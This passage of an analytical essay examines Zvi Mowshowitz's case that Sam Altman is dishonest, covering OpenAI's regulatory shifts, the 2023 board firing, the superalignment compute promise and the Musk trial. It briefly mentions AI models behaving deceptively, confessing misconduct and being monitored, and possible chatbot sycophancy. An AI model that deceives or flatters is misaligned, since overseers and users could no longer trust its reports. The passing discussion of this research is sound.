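Commercial incentives might partly explain the change. Critics in 2023 said licences would protect OpenAI from competitors, and critics in 2025 said OpenAI wanted to escape the burden of rules. Both could be right, because OpenAI's position had changed. In 2023 it had the leading model, so a licence might have held back companies trying to catch up more than it held back OpenAI. By 2025 Altman was telling Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", and the Chinese app DeepSeek had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads. A delay of a few months would now hurt OpenAI more. But someone could have told an equally good story about incentives if Altman had done the reverse.

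Mowshowitz suspects that Altman stayed candid for longer than suited the business. If he is right, Altman's early warnings were sincere, and by 2025 Altman had brought his message into line with his company's interests. The 2015 post supports the claim that the warnings were sincere, since Altman wrote it before he had a company that it could benefit. It is harder to establish that the company's interests explain the later change, because Altman's beliefs may have changed as well.

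Altman's later interviews are also inconclusive. He had passed up Fetterman's invitation to raise AI takeover with the Senate, but some months later, in October 2025, he was still willing to touch on it with Tyler Cowen.

### What OpenAI does about actual bills

Mowshowitz also accuses OpenAI of asking for rules in public while lobbying against them. Some evidence for this predates the 2025 hearing. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI law while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. One of its aims was to stop the EU from automatically treating general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk. This does not strictly contradict a request for licences on future AGI, but the senators who heard that request would probably have wanted to know about the lobbying.

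California's bill SB 1047 is a better test. By Mowshowitz's account, it would have required a company training one of the most advanced models to tell the state, share its safety plan, and take reasonable care to avoid a catastrophe. The company would not have had to wait for permission, so the bill was much weaker than what Altman had proposed in 2023. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, and the governor vetoed it the following month. This shows the company rejecting a modest rule in favour of a federal one that did not exist, nine months before Altman told Cruz that approval would be disastrous. OpenAI opposed the bill openly, so it was not saying one thing in public and another in private.

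Mowshowitz was also unmoved by OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026, which he read as public relations. His suspicion is understandable given this record, although a company's ideas can be good even if its motives for publishing them are not. The paper's proposals on taxes and working hours don't commit OpenAI to anything until a legislature takes one up, when people will be able to see whether the company's lobbyists support it.

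He had the same reaction that spring to Altman's announcement of how OpenAI's charitable foundation would spend its money. In *AI 161 Part 2* he complained of the "same old generic" language about AI bringing challenges. Dean Ball was much more hopeful, and thought even a fairly good performance by the foundation would probably do more good than all government action on AI combined. The plans did include biosecurity and AI model safety, which are more specific than the language Mowshowitz mocked, but he thought most of the money would go to good causes that were only nominally about AI.

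### Autumn 2026

After the 2025 hearing, Mowshowitz predicted that the mood in Washington would change again, as it had at least once a year. By the autumn of 2026, Altman, at least, was talking about limits. In September he backed a call by Dario Amodei of Anthropic for a slowdown.

On 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The companies would revise the limits over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before going past one. The Next Web reported that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text.

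## Does he consider Altman honest, and on what evidence?

Mowshowitz does not consider Altman honest. In his April 2026 post on the New Yorker profile, he wrote that Altman "lies quite a lot" and that this was not news. He accepted that no single incident was conclusive, but thought the pattern was clear. In *OpenAI #12* (2025), he had written that Altman's alleged lie to one board member about another was enough on its own to require firing him. These views are compatible, because one lie can justify firing a chief executive without showing that he lies habitually.

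Mowshowitz regards Altman's behaviour as an extreme form of something common, especially in California: telling people whatever keeps them feeling good and doing what you need, without much caring whether it is true. If Mowshowitz is right, Altman may often not have intended to deceive anyone. That would make individual lies harder to prove, though his assurances would be no more reliable.

### The Battle of the Board

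OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave the public almost no details. Employees protested, and Altman returned five days later with a new board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, helped remove him, then signed a letter asking for him back. Sutskever later testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

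Mowshowitz explains the fight partly by counting votes. The board once had nine members, and he counts five of them as loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever. Three of Altman's allies then left and nobody replaced them, so neither side had control, and removing one opponent could decide who ran OpenAI.

Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had tried to do this to Helen Toner. He told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, thought Toner should leave because of an article Toner had written. McCauley had said no such thing. This is the lie that Mowshowitz considers sufficient by itself. He also took these allegations from Hagey's article:

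- Altman said a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved one.
- He told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip the safety board's review. The head lawyer denied saying so.
- He did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.
- He did not tell them that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he called temporary and for tax reasons.

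The first two are alleged false statements and the last two are omissions. Mowshowitz insists that the firing was about lying and bad management, and that Altman's allies invented the story of a coup by people worried about AI safety. One of his readers objected that the article did show a factional fight over safety, since Altman had been undermining the safety board. The reader has a point, because three of the four items concern safety reviews. But even directors unconcerned about extinction would have had reason to object to false reports about what a review had approved.

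### Altman's account

Altman gave his side of the firing in January 2025, in his essay "Reflections" and in the Bloomberg interview. Mowshowitz thought the essay's passage on the firing was about as good as anyone could expect from Altman. He also praised what Altman said about Elon Musk, and agreed that some departures from OpenAI had been inevitable. He did not agree that the firing had left the company with better governance.

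Mowshowitz rejected Altman's complaint that the board had deceived him when it made Emmett Shear temporary chief executive. He says the directors still meant to bring Altman back and turned to Shear because Altman kept setting public deadlines and demanding that they all resign. Shear helped arrange Altman's return and stepped aside within days, which fits this account.

Altman also told Bloomberg that board members were "not happy" with how he had tried to get them off the board. Mowshowitz thanked him for admitting that he had tried, then asked what he had done to make them unhappy. Mowshowitz thought it "very clearly false" that Altman had not been sneaky, and inferred that Altman had probably lied to board members about each other to engineer a majority. Hagey later reported such a lie, which supports the inference, although she and Mowshowitz may have relied on some of the same people.

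Mowshowitz's other objection was to Altman's recollection of OpenAI's early pitch to recruits, which Altman described as an invitation to build AGI. Mowshowitz replied that leaked documents and the recruits' own accounts show that OpenAI had promised to build it safely, as a nonprofit, for everyone's benefit. Many of those who later left had joined for that reason.

### Did the board have to fire him?

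In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz argues that either the board had a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to act in the organisation's interests) to fire Altman, or its members are "outright lying about what happened", or both.

The directors could also be honest but mistaken about some of the items on their list. They relied heavily on Murati and Sutskever for information about what went on inside the company. Altman might also have misunderstood something McCauley said rather than made it up, though it is hard to believe that he innocently misunderstood every person on the list.

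The facts could also have permitted the board to fire Altman without requiring it to. A board that catches its chief executive lying can warn him, restrict his powers or order an investigation. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. Mowshowitz gives that review no weight, calling it "mostly fake" because it looked only for narrow kinds of potential criminality and never produced a public report. That is a good reason not to treat the review as clearing Altman, but it does not show that firing him was the only responsible choice. Mowshowitz's belief that a chief executive who lies about a fellow director should be fired "pretty much no matter what" is a view about how boards ought to behave.

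Mowshowitz also pasted Hagey's article into Claude 3.7, a chatbot made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and asked whether the board's decision was justified and necessary if the reporting was accurate. Claude answered that it appeared to be both from the board's perspective, though the board had carried it out badly. One reader expected any prompt like this to get a "sycophantic 'yes'" and asked how often similar prompts got a no. Others replied that the wording seemed neutral and that Claude 3.7 did sometimes push back. The wording does look fairly neutral, but even a frank answer could not have added much, because Mowshowitz had asked Claude to assume that the article was accurate and Claude could not check.

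### Sutskever's testimony

In October 2025, lawyers for Musk, who was suing OpenAI, questioned Sutskever under oath. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year, but had not tried because most of the board was friendly with Altman.

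In *The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (November 2025), Mowshowitz took Sutskever's testimony as confirmation of what he himself had written since 2023. Some of the memo is weaker than its summary suggests. Sutskever said he had learned from Murati that Altman set her against another executive, Daniela Amodei. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's conditions for running research, which is indecision rather than lying. A reader who had been through something similar thought it all sounded like an ordinary falling-out between co-founders.

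The same post includes the best defence of Altman's character that Mowshowitz had seen. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, predicted that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam had recently criticised OpenAI's legal tactics in public, so he was not simply repeating the company line. Mowshowitz called the description clearly inaccurate. He thinks Altman has a "rather severe" problem with lying and manipulation, even by the standards of his peers, as well as a problem with power.

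Yet Mowshowitz wrote that Altman was well "above replacement" as head of OpenAI, and that he would not want to swap him for a generic executive. Someone can do a job better than the likely alternatives without being trustworthy. But Mowshowitz's reluctance to replace Altman is hard to reconcile with the claim that any responsible board would have fired him, unless the board had someone better than a generic executive in mind. Mowshowitz thinks Murati could have had the job if the directors had explained themselves from the start.

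### Earlier incidents

Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker profile matters to Mowshowitz's case because it includes similar complaints from years before the firing. They report that in 2017 Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. When officials asked for evidence, he said he had heard things. He promised one of them he would follow up but never did. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. Mowshowitz answers that the claim was false however Altman worded it.

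Another account comes from Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI's charter said it might stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first. Amodei wanted to protect that clause in a deal with Microsoft, and Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. The reporters write that Altman does not remember this. Mowshowitz changes their wording to say that Altman *claims* not to remember, which is uncharitable, since people forget conversations from years ago.

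The strength of the pattern depends on whether the incidents are independent. Much of the evidence from 2023 came through Murati, so if she was wrong or unfair, much of it would weaken at once. Amodei's complaints come from a different period, and he and Sutskever were never close friends. Amodei now has a commercial reason to disparage Altman, but his notes describe disputes from before he left to start a rival. People who compile a file on a colleague's lies also don't record the times he told an awkward truth. But OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with losing their equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company or mention the agreements. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported as a result, though one reader pointed out that few revelations followed once OpenAI dropped the threat.

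Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it, says that Y Combinator did not fire Altman in 2019 but asked him to choose between it and OpenAI, and would have been happy with either choice. When Graham called the New Yorker's account of this false, Mowshowitz replied that Graham had misdescribed the article and had not contradicted it. But Graham was there, and if Altman's departure was as friendly as he says, it doesn't belong in the pattern.

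### The promise of computing power

OpenAI's promise to give its superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power is easier to check. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The team believed that OpenAI kept better hardware for products that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

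The percentages are not directly comparable, because OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, while the four people described a share of what it had while the team existed. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold in that time, 2% of the new total would equal the promised amount. But the team lasted less than a year, and when Jan Leike, who led it with Sutskever, complained to Murati, she reportedly did not give this explanation. She told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

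If Murati said that, OpenAI's leaders knew they were not keeping the promise, and at least one of them thought they never could have kept it. It is less certain that Altman knew this when the company made the promise. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". Mowshowitz is angriest about that use of the team, because researchers made career decisions based on an offer that OpenAI itself had proposed.

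An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied that the company's alignment team still exists and is one of its largest research programmes, with some of the most computing power. The team looks for deceptive behaviour, trains models to confess to misconduct and monitors their written reasoning. Roon said this was as much about existential safety as the superalignment team's work had been. Mowshowitz conceded that the work is good and worth doing, but he regards it as mostly "mundane alignment", meaning that it improves present systems in the hope that the methods will carry over to superintelligence. He doubts that they will, and allowed that superalignment might always have been "fake" in that sense. Roon's reply is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI has abandoned alignment, but it does not show that the company kept its promise.

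### Whether Altman owned part of OpenAI

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. In September 2024, news reports suggested he would receive a very large stake when the company restructured. He told employees there were no such plans, according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and a year later Altman still held no direct equity, according to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). Events have supported his denial, and he now says turning down the stock was a mistake because it made people trust him less.

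Altman does have what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI through an old Y Combinator investment. Tech Brew reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested in court that Altman had misled the Senate because of this stake. This is weak evidence for calling Altman a liar. Rude Vulture, a little-known site, reports testimony that OpenAI's website had mentioned the stake for as long as the witness could remember. If that is right, Altman was hardly hiding it, though he could easily have mentioned it to the senators.

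His other investments are a better reason for concern. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a court exhibit listing his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy. The figures are from the end of 2025, so they cannot show what he should have disclosed in 2023. But Altman does have a financial interest in OpenAI's deals, even if he has no equity in OpenAI itself.

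### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026, and Altman testified on 12 May. He said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) recounts Molo asking Altman whether he always told the truth. Altman said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not. He denied lying to advance his business interests.

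Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and Altman told the court that he disagreed. Their sworn testimony counts for more than his general statement about his own character, because they described particular events that documents or other witnesses could contradict. Toner said the firing had "no one single cause" and attributed it to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, much as Mowshowitz does.

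OpenAI's win in Musk's lawsuit is not evidence either way about Altman's honesty, because the jury never had to decide whom to believe. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS.

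### Is Mowshowitz fair to him?

Mowshowitz had already sided with Altman over the falling-out with Musk, and the trial gave his view some support. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* describes OpenAI's lawyer producing documents that contradicted Musk's testimony. In April, Graham had defended Altman by writing that he was not "qualitatively different" from other powerful people in Silicon Valley and, he thought, no less honest than Musk. The contradictions in Musk's testimony make that defence look rather faint.

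Siding with Altman against Musk was easy for Mowshowitz, since he thinks Musk's company xAI handles safety worse than OpenAI does. Amodei is a harder test of his impartiality because Mowshowitz favours Anthropic. He criticised Amodei's essay for dismissing the same dangers that Altman's essays neglect, but that was a complaint about emphasis. When Altman and Amodei remember a conversation differently, Mowshowitz believes Amodei. This is reasonable because Amodei has notes and Altman often has no recollection, though Mowshowitz might have reminded his readers at that point that Amodei runs a competitor.

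He also judged Anthropic less harshly than OpenAI when both companies began paying for commentary. OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show, and promised in the contract to leave its editorial decisions alone. Mowshowitz dismissed the promise because the show would report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying. He thought the Anthropic Institute made more sense because it would not exist without Anthropic's funding, whereas TBPN had been independent. He added that nobody who takes a lab's money can be fully objective, even when everyone is trying hard.
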